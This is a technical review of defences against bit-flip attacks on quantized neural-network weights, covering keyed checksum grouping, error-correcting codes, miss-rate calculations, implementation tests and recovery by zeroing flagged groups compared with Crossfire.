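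The best recent test of keyed grouping comes from SANAI (November 2026), which Rahaman and colleagues combined with an error-correcting code. The code protects the top four bits of each weight in groups of 24. Each group and its check bits form a codeword. The code can repair up to four flipped bits per codeword, but the repair fails if more than four flip.

Rahaman and colleagues ran progressive bit search for 500 flips, then applied the same flips under both groupings. They protected about 10% of the weights, concentrating on the most sensitive layers. Each table cell lists the result for neighboring groups first, then for keyed groups.

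| Network and dataset | Overloaded codewords | Most errors in one codeword | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 22 / 0 | 14 / 3 | 10.1 / 94.9 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 14 / 0 | 15 / 3 | 35.0 / 94.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 26 / 0 | 13 / 2 | 1.2 / 75.5 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 49 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 0.9 / 75.8 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 14 / 0 | 12 / 2 | 0.0 / 1.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 9 / 5 | 12 / 2 | 1.7 / 81.9 |

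Keyed grouping clearly spreads the flips out, but some of these figures are questionable. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the accuracies for neighboring groups match those of the unprotected networks to two decimal places. That would be unlikely if the code had repaired anything, so the column may describe networks with no protection. The last row must also contain a mistake, because a codeword needs at least five errors to be overloaded and the reported maximum is 2. ResNet-18 failed on ImageNet despite having no overloaded codewords, which Rahaman and colleagues attribute to damage in the unprotected 90% of the model.

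A separate series of attacks on ResNet-18 with ImageNet gives a better comparison of accuracy. After 100 flips, accuracy was 46.0% with neighboring groups and 75.4% with keyed groups, compared with 76.1% before the attack. Keyed grouping made no difference against an attack of only ten flips that ignored the defence, at least with groups as small as 24. No codeword had more than one error under either grouping in that attack.

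#### The bound on the fullest group

Rahaman and colleagues also give a bound on how many flips land in the fullest codeword. If F flips fall among M codewords, the expected maximum is

O(F/M + log M / log log M)

The O means "at most some constant multiple of", so the formula describes how the maximum grows but does not give a definite limit. The proof treats the flips as balls thrown into bins. It assumes that the permutation is uniformly random, that the attacker chooses the flips without knowing the permutation, and that each flip is equally likely to land in any of the M codewords.

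That last assumption holds if one permutation covers all the protected weights, as in SANAI's pseudocode, but the main text describes a separate permutation for each layer. With separate permutations, an attack on one layer can affect only that layer's codewords, so M should count only those. This may explain some of the remaining failures on two compact networks, MobileNet-V2 and EfficientNet-B0. Keyed grouping reduced the number of overloaded codewords from 17–42 to 0–3, and the remaining ones were all in the classifier layer, where the attack had concentrated.

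Rahaman and colleagues treat the bound as constant when F is much smaller than M log M, but its second term grows slowly with M. They take the result from Raab and Steger's *Balls into Bins*, which derives that term for equal numbers of balls and bins. The bound is very loose for short attacks. In SANAI's worked example, with ten flips and 1,000 codewords, it gives a maximum of about 3.6 flips in any one codeword, although there is a 96% chance that all ten land in different codewords.

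#### What carries over to a checksum

The spreading of flips carries over to checksums because it depends only on where the permutation sends each weight. The safety margin doesn't carry over, because SANAI's code can repair any four errors in a codeword, while a checksum can miss two. If no group has more than two or three flips, the code can repair them all, but the checksum may still miss some.

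The difference is large even with groups of the same size. With 1,000 groups, a blind attacker needs about 45 flips before the expected number of pairs of flips in the same group reaches one, and about 740 before the expected number of groups with five or more flips reaches one.

RADAR's groups are also much larger. If 500 flips landed at random among the roughly 1.2 million weights that SANAI protected in ResNet-18, two or three pairs of flips would fall in the same group if groups held 24 weights, and more than 50 pairs would if groups held 512. The checksum would still flag hundreds of groups, so the defender would know about the attack but miss some of the damaged groups.

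For a checksum, the expected number of shared pairs is a better guide than SANAI's bound, because a bound that allows three or four flips in a group doesn't determine whether two of them cancel.

### Generating the grouping

Storing a permutation as a table takes far more space than storing the signatures. The table for a layer of 36,864 weights needs 16 bits per entry, or about 74 KB, while the layer's 72 two-bit signatures take 18 bytes. For all of ResNet-18, the table would be more than twice the size of the 8-bit model. It is too large for secure on-chip memory, and if it were kept in ordinary memory, an attacker could read it. The attacker could also flip bits in the table, which could trigger false alarms and make the program zero healthy weights.

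A better approach is to keep a short key on the chip and regenerate the permutation from it, as SANAI does. A program can do this by shuffling a list of all the positions with a keyed random-number generator, but the list takes up temporary memory that must also be inaccessible to the attacker.

Another option is a cipher that maps each position to its shuffled position without a table. Ordinary block ciphers work on power-of-two ranges, but most layers have other sizes. Black and Rogaway, in *Ciphers with Arbitrary Finite Domains*, studied ways to build ciphers for a range of any size. A common method is to use a cipher on the next larger power of two and re-encrypt the result until it falls within the layer. With 36,864 weights and a 16-bit cipher, this takes fewer than two encryptions per weight on average.

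The swap-or-not shuffle also works for any size. In each round, it pairs up positions using a secret number, and a keyed random bit decides whether each pair swaps. Running the rounds backwards restores the original order. The shuffle has strong security proofs, but *An enciphering scheme based on a card shuffle* (Morris, Hoang and Rogaway) lists 340 rounds for a range of a billion. At that rate, one pass over ResNet-18 would take about four billion rounds, which is far too slow for a quick check. The 340-round figure is for an attacker who can see up to 100 million input-output pairs, while an attacker on the weights normally sees none.

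#### A cheaper keyed grouping

A defender can get almost the same protection by giving each row its own secret shift. As before, the layer has G rows of D weights, but each row's shift is now a random number from 0 to D − 1 that the program generates from the key. In Python:

```
def group_of(i, D, shift):
    row, col = divmod(i, D)
    return (col - shift[row]) % D
```

Two weights in the same row never share a group, while two in different rows share one with probability 1/D, whichever weights the attacker chooses. For the layer of 36,864 weights, this probability is 1/72, almost the same as the 511/36,863 that a full permutation would give. The program needs only 512 small numbers for this layer and can read the weights in their normal order.

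The drawback is that the grouping is more regular. An attacker who learned that two weights share a group would know the relative shift of their rows, and therefore D pairs that share a group instead of one. Neither Li and colleagues nor Rahaman and colleagues tested this layout, so only the arithmetic supports it.

All of these methods need a cryptographic generator. SANAI's hardware checker uses a simple shift register to generate the keystream that hides its parity bits, and Rahaman and colleagues note that an observer could predict such a stream after seeing about 40 bits of it. The checker also uses runs of 16 consecutive weights instead of keyed groups, because the weights arrive one at a time. Its very low hardware overhead therefore doesn't show that keyed grouping would also have low overhead.

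### Changing the key

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) protects whole layers with a hash computed in a secret order. The user can choose a different order for each layer or change it at any time. Keyed grouping also allows this, but every change requires new golden signatures.

After changing the key, the defender should compute the new signatures from a trusted copy of the model, not from the weights in memory. If two flips in memory had cancelled under the old key, signatures computed from those weights would include the damage, and later checks would miss it. With a trusted copy, changing the key exposes most of these pairs. In the layer of 36,864 weights with groups of 512, two flips that shared a group under the old key have a 98.6% chance of being in different groups under the new one. Each would then raise an alarm unless its new group contained another flip.

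A defender without constant access to a trusted copy can prepare several keys in advance, compute golden signatures for each, and alternate between them. Every extra key requires another full set of signatures in secure memory.

### Undoing the shuffle before editing weights

The network needs its weights in their original order, so RADAR must reverse the interleaving before it sets a flagged group to zero. SANAI similarly applies the inverse permutation after repairing the weights.

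A program can avoid moving the weights by keeping one running total per group and adding each weight to its group's total as it arrives. It still needs the inverse mapping to find the weights in a flagged group. With the row shifts above, group g has one weight in each row, at column (g + shift[row]) mod D. A mistake in this mapping would leave the corrupted weight in place and zero healthy ones. To check for this, one can flip a known bit in a test copy and confirm that the program zeroes that weight.

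## How much the check detects

Researchers use "detection rate" for two things. The per-attack rate is the share of attacks in which the check flags at least one group. The per-flip rate is the share of flipped bits that lie in flagged groups. The per-flip rate limits how much damage the program can remove, because it zeroes only flagged groups. If an attacker flips ten bits and the check flags the groups containing nine of them, the attack counts as detected, but one corrupted weight remains in the model.

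In RADAR's best-known result, Li and colleagues report that the check detects an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips (96.1%) in ResNet-18. This rate is per flip, and the share of whole attacks that go unseen is lower. They ran 100 attacks of ten flips each, so the check missed about 39 of 1,000 flips. An attack goes unseen only if the check misses all ten of its flips. That could have happened in at most three attacks, and only if 30 of the missed flips belonged to those three.

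Comparisons between papers often mix per-attack and per-flip detection rates. Javaheripi and Koushanfar define HASHTAG's detection rate per attack and note that RADAR counts flips instead, but their results table puts both rates in the same column.

### RADAR's tests on image networks

Li and colleagues tried group sizes from 4 to 64 on ResNet-20 and from 64 to 1,024 on ResNet-18, with and without interleaving. For each setting, they counted how many of the ten flips from progressive bit search the check detected.

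On ResNet-20 without interleaving, the check caught nearly all ten flips with the smallest groups but only about seven with groups of 64. Interleaving increased the number caught with large groups. On ResNet-18, the interleaved check caught about 9.5 of ten flips with large groups.

The check probably missed flips in the two networks for different reasons. On ResNet-20, where the search chose only MSBs, the missed flips must have shared groups with other flips. A randomly masked sum misses only half of the groups with an even number of MSB flips, so about six flips in ten must have been in such groups for three in ten to go undetected. Smaller groups or better grouping would remedy this.

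On ResNet-18, flips outside the MSB probably account for most of the undetected 4%. A third signature bit would help detect these flips, at least those in MSB−1, but better grouping would not.

### A test on graph networks

Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (*Crossfire*, 2025) tested RADAR on graph neural networks, which process data made of connected points, such as the atoms in a molecule. They used 8-bit networks trained on six molecular datasets, and set RADAR to use groups of 16 weights and two-bit signatures. They attacked the networks with 5 to 55 bit flips, using either progressive bit search or IBFA, which is designed to make a graph network ignore the structure of its input.

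The check detected every attack in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack, but the per-flip rates varied widely.

| Dataset | Flips detected, progressive bit search | Flips detected, IBFA |
|---|---|---|
| bace | 97% | 63% |
| hiv | 98% | 85% |
| muv | 99% | 88% |
| pcba | 98% | 68% |
| tox21 | 69% | 95% |
| toxcast | 98% | 95% |

The two measures can differ widely. On the bace dataset, the check detected every IBFA attack, yet more than a third of the flips were in groups that the check did not flag.

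The 100% per-attack detection rate is less impressive than it looks. The flip counts that Kummer and colleagues discuss are 5, 15, 25 and 55, all odd. When the total number of MSB flips is odd, at least one group must contain an odd number of them, and that group raises an alarm. If the attacks flipped only MSBs, the check was therefore certain to detect every attack. An even number of flips would have been a harder test.

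The low per-flip rates may also be a poor guide to how much RADAR detects with all its features. Kummer and colleagues mention neither masking nor interleaving in their summary of the method, and without these features, flips clustered in neighboring weights would cancel more often.

### Calculating the chance that an attack goes unseen

Li and colleagues also estimated a per-attack miss rate by simulating a million attacks, each flipping ten random MSBs in a layer of 512 weights. The check missed about 1 attack in 100,000 with groups of 32 and about 1 in 1,000,000 with groups of 16.

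The cancellation rule is enough to reproduce these figures. An attack made up entirely of MSB flips escapes detection only if every group it hits contains an even number of flips and their changes cancel. With a random mask, the changes in a group with an even number of flips cancel half the time.

With G = 32, the layer has 16 groups. The most likely way to escape is for the ten flips to land as five pairs. If the flips hit ten different weights, the probability of this pattern is

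C(16, 5) × C(32, 2)⁵ / C(512, 10) ≈ 0.00042

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying by 1/32, the chance that all five pairs cancel, gives about 13 escapes per million attacks. The next table adds the other patterns, with all figures per million attacks.

| Where the ten flips land | Chance that all cancel | G = 32: land this way | G = 32: escape | G = 16: land this way | G = 16: escape |
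|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups of two | 1/32 | 420 | 13.1 | 16.0 | 0.50 |
| One group of four, three of two | 1/16 | 102 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| Any other all-even pattern | 1/8 or more | 4.7 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Total | | 527 | 20.1 | 17.5 | 0.60 |

The predicted miss rates are therefore 2.0 in 100,000 for groups of 32, which is twice the reported figure, and 0.6 in 1,000,000 for groups of 16. With groups of 32, a million rounds should have produced about 20 misses. The chance of getting as few as ten is about 1%, so Li and colleagues probably rounded to the nearest power of ten.

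The second reported figure is based on about one missed attack in a million simulated rounds. That result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per million, so the calculation is more reliable than the simulation here.

This short Python function does the calculation for any layer that divides evenly into groups:

```
from math import comb

def miss_rate(n, G, F):
    ways = [1] + [0] * F
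    for _ in range(n // G):
        ways = [sum(ways[f - k] * (comb(G, k) / 2 if k else 1)
                    for k in range(0, f + 1, 2))
                for f in range(F + 1)]
    return ways[F] / comb(n, F)
```

Here n is the number of weights in the layer, G is the group size and F is the number of MSB flips. The function assumes that the mask bits are independent and that the flips are random with respect to the grouping.

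Li and colleagues conclude that the risk is even smaller in full-sized networks because they have more weights. This conclusion is right for their settings, but the risk depends on the number of groups, not the number of weights. A ResNet-18 layer of 36,864 weights has 72 groups when G = 512, more than the 16 or 32 in the simulation, so the miss rate is lower.

The number of flips matters more than either. The next table gives the chance of missing an attack whose flips all hit one layer.

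| MSB flips | 512 weights, G = 32 | 512 weights, G = 16 | 36,864 weights, G = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 68 | 1 in 144 |
| 4 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Any odd number | Never | Never | Never |

Attacks that flip only a few bits are the hardest to detect, because the changes have to cancel out in only one or two groups. A few flips are enough to disable some networks. Javaheripi and Koushanfar needed an average of three flips to reduce MobileNetV2 to random guessing on ImageNet, compared with eight for ResNet-18.

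Under the same assumptions, the check would miss about 17% of individual flips in the simulated layer with groups of 32, even though it would miss only 1 attack in 50,000. With groups of 16, it would miss about 11% of flips. A defender who only needs to detect an attack can therefore use much larger groups than one who relies on zeroing to repair the model.

The simulation does not show whether the mask is useful. If the simulated weights were equally likely to be positive or negative, random MSB flips would raise and lower them equally often, and a plain sum would have the same miss rate as a masked one.

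All these figures also assume that the flips land together. In practice they may be spread out. Kummer and colleagues cite an estimate that 25 consecutive flips would take hours. A check that runs between the first MSB flip and the second will detect the first, so two flips can escape only if both land between consecutive checks. Frequent checks therefore reduce the miss rate below the values in the table. The program should also record each alarm, since a later flip could make the signature match again.

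### False alarms

If the program is correct, the check cannot raise an alarm on an unchanged model. The signature depends only on the stored weights, the grouping and the mask, so while these stay the same, the integer sum is exactly the same whatever input the network is processing. Javaheripi and Koushanfar give the same reason for HASHTAG's false alarm rate of zero.

Unlike the checksum, detectors that monitor the network's behavior can raise false alarms on a clean model. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to recognize attacks from statistics about each layer's output, which vary with the input. In tests with one to eight random flips, its false alarm rate was between 2.9% and 4.2%. At 3%, a thousand checks of a clean model would produce about 30 false alarms, which would be too many if every alarm set weights to zero.

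A checksum can still raise an alarm when there is no attacker. For example, it may correctly detect that an ordinary memory error has changed a weight. Such errors are rare on servers with ECC. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) found that errors too severe for ECC to correct affected an average of 0.03% of servers each month. For GPU memory, *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports ten double-bit errors and nine contained uncorrectable memory errors among the H100 GPUs of one cluster.

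Few of these errors would trigger the check. The hardware reports many of them itself, and others hit data that is not part of the model. Even when a random single-bit error reaches an 8-bit weight, it changes the two-bit signature only about a quarter of the time, averaged over the eight bit positions. A single alarm could still come from such an error, so it doesn't prove an attack, but several flagged groups within a few hours would be hard to explain as independent accidents.

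Updating the model without updating the golden signatures is a more serious problem. If the new weights are very different, each group's new signature has about a one in four chance of matching the old one, at least when the groups are large. The check would flag around three-quarters of the groups, and automatic zeroing would destroy a working model. An error in loading the masking key has much the same effect. The program should replace the weights and signatures together, and stop instead of zeroing when a large share of the groups fails at once.

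### Testing an implementation

Testing should start with the clean model, which should run for a long time without an alarm. The tester should then load the wrong golden signatures and confirm that the check flags most groups, because a broken checker that never raises an alarm would pass the first test. In their SANAI work, Rahaman and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their hardware checker. It raised no flags on 100 images with the correct weights, but raised a flag on every image when they loaded weights without the embedded parity bits.

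#### Single flips in every bit position

The next step is to flip one bit at a time and record the results separately for each position, because an overall average can hide a failure at one position. Rahaman and colleagues injected 8,774 flips at each of the eight positions. One of their two designs caught every flip in the second-highest bit and half of those in the next bit down, but none in the sign bit. A sign flip moved that design's sum by exactly two periods of its code, which left the result unchanged.

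With a two-bit RADAR signature, the detection rate should be 100% for the most significant bit and roughly halve with each lower bit. If the rate for the most significant bit is only about 50%, the program is probably keeping the wrong bits of the sum, for example by shifting it eight places instead of seven.

#### Groups with one, two and more flips

The tester should then put known numbers of MSB flips into the same group, because each count has a definite expected result.

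| MSB flips in the group | Expected alarm rate | Likely cause of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | Wrong rounding or wrong signature bits |
| Two | 50% | 0%: the program has lost S_A, perhaps by summing in 8 bits |
| Three | 100% | Same causes as for one flip |
| Four | 50% | Same causes as for two flips |

The detection rate for pairs of flips should not depend on their directions. If the check always detects pairs flipped in the same direction and never detects pairs flipped in opposite directions, the program is not applying the mask. If this happens only when the two weights are certain distances apart, such as 16 places, the masking key is repeating. In a test of a thousand pairs, the detection rate should be between about 47% and 53%.

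These counts are also useful in tests with real attacks. The overall detection rate per flip depends on both how well the checksum works and how often flips share a group. Reporting results separately for groups with one, two, and three or more flips shows which of the two caused a poor result.

#### Which attacks to use

Progressive bit search is the natural attack to start with, because an open-source version exists and most earlier work used it. The tester should include both even and odd numbers of flips, starting from two. Running the attack until accuracy falls to random guessing is also worthwhile, because the number of flips this takes varies so much. In Javaheripi and Koushanfar's tests, it took an average of 18 flips for ResNet-20 and 90 for VGG11.

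Attackers may also have other goals, such as planting a hidden trojan in the network or extracting the model (*DeepNcode*, 2024). A checksum detects only changed bits, so the attacker's goal affects detection mainly by changing where the flips land. In the SANAI tests, one attack made the network classify images from one category as another, and 97% of its flips hit the final classifier layer. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, this layer has only 5,120 weights, or ten groups of 512, so two flips would share a group about 10% of the time.

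Random bit flips are most useful as a test of coverage when the tester flips bits in every tensor and reports each type of tensor separately. If the flips are chosen uniformly from the whole model, few land in the small high-precision tensors, where a flip can change the outputs much more. In the image and speech networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested, a flip in the median bias tensor changed the outputs 65 to 12,000 times as much, measured by squared error, as one in the median 8-bit tensor.

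#### How many runs are enough

If the check detects all N independent attacks in a test, its true miss rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. If every attack raised an alarm, Li and colleagues' 100 attacks could therefore show a miss rate below about 3%, and the 50 attacks that Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran on each network could show one below about 6%. Showing a miss rate below one in a million would take about three million attacks, all of them detected.

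Running millions of gradient searches is impractical, so the tester can save the flips from 50 or 100 searches and replay each set under thousands of different defender keys, meaning different groupings and masks. Each replay is fast because only the groups that contain flips need new signatures. This measures the effect of the keys precisely, but the test still covers only 50 or 100 different attacks.

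Repeating some attacks is useful only if the keys change. Galil and colleagues note that their basic sign-flip attack is deterministic, so it selects the same weights on every run. Fifty runs against a single key would therefore all give the same result.

Tests that also measure accuracy need enough seeds to include rare failures. In *Rotated Robustness*, 26 out of 500 sets of random flips caused a catastrophic failure in OPT-125M, while most of the others did little harm. At that rate, a test with ten seeds would miss such a failure more than half the time, and a 95% chance of seeing one would require 57 seeds.

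## Recovering by setting flagged groups to zero

A changed signature shows which group contains a corrupted weight, but not which weight it is or what its value was. RADAR repairs the model by setting every weight in that group to zero, then continues running it. This needs no spare copy of the model and immediately restores most of the lost accuracy.

### The procedure

When a signature does not match, the program does the following:

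1. Use the inverse of the grouping to find where the group's G weights sit in the layer.
2. Set each of them to zero.
3. Run the layer with the repaired weights and continue the inference.

The program has to repair the weights before the layer uses them. An interleaved group is spread over the whole layer, so the program cannot finish the group's sum until it has read almost all of the layer. If the layer's computation has already started, the program should discard the output and run the layer again.

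The integer written to a flagged group must also represent the number zero. Some quantization schemes represent zero with a nonzero integer, called the zero point, and writing 0 in such a layer would set all G weights in the group to the wrong value.

A zeroed group has a sum of 0 and a signature of 00, which may differ from its golden signature. If it does, every later pass would flag the group again, so the program should change the golden signature to 00 after the repair. A later MSB flip in that group would still raise an alarm because it would turn a 0 into −128.

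Zeroing does not suit normalization weights or scale factors, because a single zero can silence a whole channel. These tensors are small enough for the defender to keep a protected copy and restore the exact values.

### Why zeroing does less harm than the flip

Most weights are close to zero, so setting one to zero changes it far less than an MSB flip does. In the earlier group of 12, −7, 30 and −20, a flip turns −7 into 121. If all four inputs are 1, the group should contribute 15 to the output. With the flip it contributes 143, an error of 128. After the group is set to zero it contributes 0, an error of 15.

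This explanation is incomplete for large groups. An MSB flip adds 128², or 16,384, to the total squared error of the weights. Zeroing a group adds G × r², where r is the root-mean-square size of its weights. With G = 32, zeroing adds less error than the flip when r is below about 23 steps. With G = 512, r has to be below about 6, and it probably exceeds that in many layers.

Zeroing can still help because it spreads the error across channels, while the attacker's flip was chosen to do damage and puts all of its error into one. In a ResNet-18 layer with 64 output channels of 576 weights each, an interleaved group of 512 takes about eight weights from every channel, so no channel loses much. Without interleaving, zeroing a group of 512 neighboring weights could remove almost an entire channel. Interleaving may improve the repair as well as the detection, although Li and colleagues did not test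 the two effects separately.

Zeroing damaged weights predates RADAR. In *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*, Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017) used one of each weight's 16 bits as a parity bit and set any weight that failed the check to zero. They measured the highest rate of random bit errors at which a network kept 95% of its original accuracy. Their method raised this rate from 0.002% to 0.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and from 0.0001% to 0.025% for a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. For a handwritten-digit classifier that already tolerated errors well, the rate less than doubled, from 1.2% to 2.1%.

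The method fails when too many weights are damaged. The SANAI paper by Rahaman and colleagues cites earlier results in which a ResNet-50 protected this way scored 75.9% on ImageNet with 1.5% of bits flipped, 18.8% with 3% and 0.4% with 6%. Those rates amount to millions of flips, far more than in the attacks RADAR targets.

### RADAR's recovery results

Li and colleagues measured accuracy after zeroing the flagged groups in networks attacked with five or ten bit flips. Clean accuracy was 90.15% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 69.79% for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. All figures in the table are percentages.

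| Network and group size | 5 flips, not interleaved | 5 flips, interleaved | 10 flips, not interleaved | 10 flips, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, no repair | 40.72 | 40.72 | 18.01 | 18.01 |
| ResNet-20, G = 8 | 82.66 | 85.64 | 80.86 | 81.07 |
| ResNet-20, G = 16 | 76.39 | 83.72 | 70.53 | 77.96 |
| ResNet-20, G = 32 | 68.06 | 73.35 | 61.62 | 61.32 |
| ResNet-18, no repair | 5.66 | 5.66 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
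| ResNet-18, G = 128 | 66.60 | 67.51 | 62.69 | 66.33 |
| ResNet-18, G = 256 | 65.12 | 66.15 | 59.95 | 64.96 |
| ResNet-18, G = 512 | 62.89 | 62.87 | 57.46 | 60.69 |

Setting flagged groups to zero restores much of the accuracy lost to bit flips. After ten flips, ResNet-18 with interleaved groups recovers from 0.18% to 66.33% at a group size of 128 and to 60.69% at 512. ResNet-20 recovers from 18.01% to 81.07% at a group size of 8, but only to 61.32% at 32.

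Recovery was better with interleaving in ten of the twelve comparisons, although Li and colleagues write that it is consistently better. Interleaving made no real difference for ResNet-18 with five flips and groups of 512, and ResNet-20 did 0.3 points worse with it at ten flips and groups of 32. That gap is small enough to be noise, and the paper doesn't report the spread between runs.

The abstract also overstates the result. It gives ResNet-18's recovered accuracy after ten flips as "above 69%", but the best figure in the table is 66.33% for ten flips and 67.51% even for five. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues report recovery to above 60% with groups of 512, which matches the table.

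### Why so few missing weights cost nine points

Ten flips can flag at most ten groups, so with G = 512, zeroing removes at most 5,120 of ResNet-18's roughly 11.7 million weights, or 0.04%. Accuracy is still 9.1 points below the clean model's. Li and colleagues do not explain the gap, so what follows is inference.

Some of the loss probably comes from flips that the check missed. With ten flips and interleaving, ResNet-18 lost 3.5 points at G = 128 and 4.8 at G = 256. Linear extrapolation to a group size of zero leaves a loss of about two points that does not depend on how many weights the program zeroes. The same calculation for five flips gives about one point. This would fit a loss of roughly two points from missed flips and seven from zeroing, but the estimate rests on very few measurements.

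The zeroed weights are also likely to be in sensitive layers. In every network that Rahaman and colleagues studied for SANAI, a few early or narrow layers were fragile and held few weights, while the large late layers were robust. Attacks often target the early layers. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) lists 24 flips that disabled a ResNet-18, and 17 of them fall in the first tenth of the model's memory pages.

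Setting a group of 512 weights to zero removes a large part of a small layer. ResNet-18's first layer has only 9,408 weights, so zeroing one flagged group removes 5.4% of them, and zeroing ten would remove more than half. In the network's largest layers, a group is about 0.02% of the weights.

Before deployment, a defender can zero sample groups in each layer of the clean model and measure how much the accuracy drops. If the drop is too large for a layer, the defender needs to use smaller groups or keep a protected copy of that layer. A copy of ResNet-18's first layer would take 9.4 KB.

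### What zeroing cannot repair, and what it can break

Zeroing does not restore the original weights, and it leaves missed flips in place. Each detected flip in a new group zeroes that whole group, so the losses add up if the attack continues. A hundred detected flips in separate groups of 512 would zero 51,200 weights in ResNet-18.

An attacker can also use the repair to do damage. A flip in a low bit may be almost harmless, but if it changes the signature, the program sets the whole group to zero. With a two-bit signature, about a quarter of random flips are detected. A hundred random flips, which lower an unprotected ResNet-18's accuracy by less than 1%, would therefore cause the program to zero about 25 groups, or about 12,800 weights, which could easily do more harm than the flips themselves.

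Setting flagged groups to zero is a particular concern for language models, because some depend heavily on a few weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set such weights to zero in OLMo-1B. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose 3,663-fold. Its accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell from about 61% to 27%, close to random guessing. Perplexity also rose by orders of magnitude in OLMo-7B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

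The repair is unlikely to zero one of these weights by accident. In a matrix of 58.7 million weights with secret groups of 512, a flip elsewhere has about a 1 in 115,000 chance of sharing a group with any particular weight. But an attacker who knows where the critical weight is can flip one of its lower bits and let the program zero it. The defender should store exact copies of such weights and restore them after every repair. The defender can't identify them by size alone, since zeroing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect.

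### Changing fewer weights

The program could limit the damage by checking the weights in the flagged group before zeroing it. An MSB flip usually turns a small weight into a very large one, so if only one weight in the group has a magnitude of 96 or more, that weight is most likely the flipped one. In the four-weight example, flipping the top bit of 121 back restores −7.

The program cannot use the signature to confirm which weight was flipped, because flipping the top bit of any weight changes the sum by 128. An attacker can also pick a weight that doesn't stand out after the flip, such as 64, which becomes −64. If no weight is clearly suspect, the program can still set the group to zero.

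BARE-AI (Rahaman et al.) also repairs only suspicious weights. After an alarm, it identifies the layers whose outputs have shifted most, then resets anomalous weights toward each layer's clean statistics. The paper reports near-clean accuracy for image networks but only partial recovery for language models.

#### Crossfire

Crossfire, which Kummer and colleagues designed for graph networks, tries to restore the exact model. Before deployment, it sets the smallest 75% of weights to zero. Attackers tend to flip the top bits of weights near zero, so zeroing a damaged weight often restores its correct value.

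Crossfire also plants honeypots, neurons rescaled to attract the attacker's bit flips, and keeps their original weights in secure storage. When a layer's hash changes, Crossfire uses hashes of the layer's rows and columns to narrow down which weights were changed. It restores honeypot weights from storage and clears the top bits of weights outside the layer's normal range. If neither works, it zeroes the suspect weights. A final hash of each layer shows whether the repair is exact.

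Kummer and colleagues criticize RADAR for only partially restoring accuracy and for causing "collateral damage" to healthy weights when many bits flip. They also point out that a defender needs test data to find out how well the model works after flagged groups are set to zero.

Kummer and colleagues compared the two methods in the same graph-network tests that produced the detection rates above. They used groups of 16 for RADAR and describe this as the size Li and colleagues recommend, although Li and colleagues preferred groups of 8 for ResNet-20 and 512 for ResNet-18.

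The next table gives the average score after the attack and after the repair. Scores are average precision for muv and pcba, and area under the ROC curve for the other datasets. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5.

| Dataset | Clean | IBFA, RADAR | IBFA, Crossfire | Progressive bit search, RADAR | Progressive bit search, Crossfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bace | 0.80 | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.67 → 0.80 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.72 → 0.80 |
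| hiv | 0.71 | 0.53 → 0.58 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.55 → 0.71 |
| muv | 0.12 | 0.03 → 0.12 | 0.03 → 0.12 | 0.09 → 0.12 | 0.07 → 0.11 |
| pcba | 0.21 | 0.07 → 0.20 | 0.06 → 0.19 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.12 → 0.20 |
| tox21 | 0.66 | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.58 → 0.65 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| toxcast | 0.58 | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.58 → 0.58 |

Zeroing did better here than the criticism suggests. It brought the score to within 0.01 of the clean model's in nine of the twelve cases, and in no case was the average score lower than after the attack. The clear failure was hiv under IBFA, where zeroing recovered only 0.05 of the 0.18 lost. The check had flagged 85% of the flips in that case, compared with 68% for pcba, which recovered almost completely, so a few missed flips can evidently matter more than one would expect from the detection rate.

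Kummer and colleagues report that Crossfire improves quality after repair by 10.85% on average over RADAR and the earlier honeypot defence NeuroPots. Most of that advantage seems to be over NeuroPots. Judging by the rounded scores in the table, Crossfire's average advantage over RADAR is only about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from hiv.

The stronger evidence for Crossfire is that it sometimes restored the network exactly to its pre-attack state, which is the pruned model rather than the original. It did this in 18% to 95% of runs, depending on the dataset and attack, while RADAR never did.

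Crossfire may also make attacks more damaging before the repair. Scores after an attack were lower with Crossfire than with RADAR in ten of the twelve cases. Kummer and colleagues found no significant increase in vulnerability at their strict threshold of 0.001, but their p-value of 0.005 would count as significant in most studies.

### Choosing a response to an alarm

Li and colleagues mention that a system could also respond to an alarm by halting, waiting for a clean copy of the weights, or handing over to a second system. They prefer zeroing because these alternatives could take too long. Kummer and colleagues repeat this objection to reloading, but neither group measured the delay.

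Reloading is fast for a small model with a trusted copy on the same machine. An 8-bit ResNet-18 takes up about 12 MB, which a drive reading 500 MB per second can supply in under 25 milliseconds, whereas a single inference took 3.27 seconds on the processor that Li and colleagues simulated. The program needs to reload only the damaged layer, which is at most 2.4 MB. In this case, reloading immediately is better than accepting a nine-point loss.

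Zeroing now and reloading later makes sense when the clean copy is slow to reach and the system has to keep working. For example, a device may need to download its weights over a poor connection, and a language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights would take about 16 seconds to reload in full from the same drive. Zeroing keeps the model usable in the meantime, as long as the defender has tested how much it reduces accuracy. Permanent zeroing is a last resort for devices that cannot get a clean copy.

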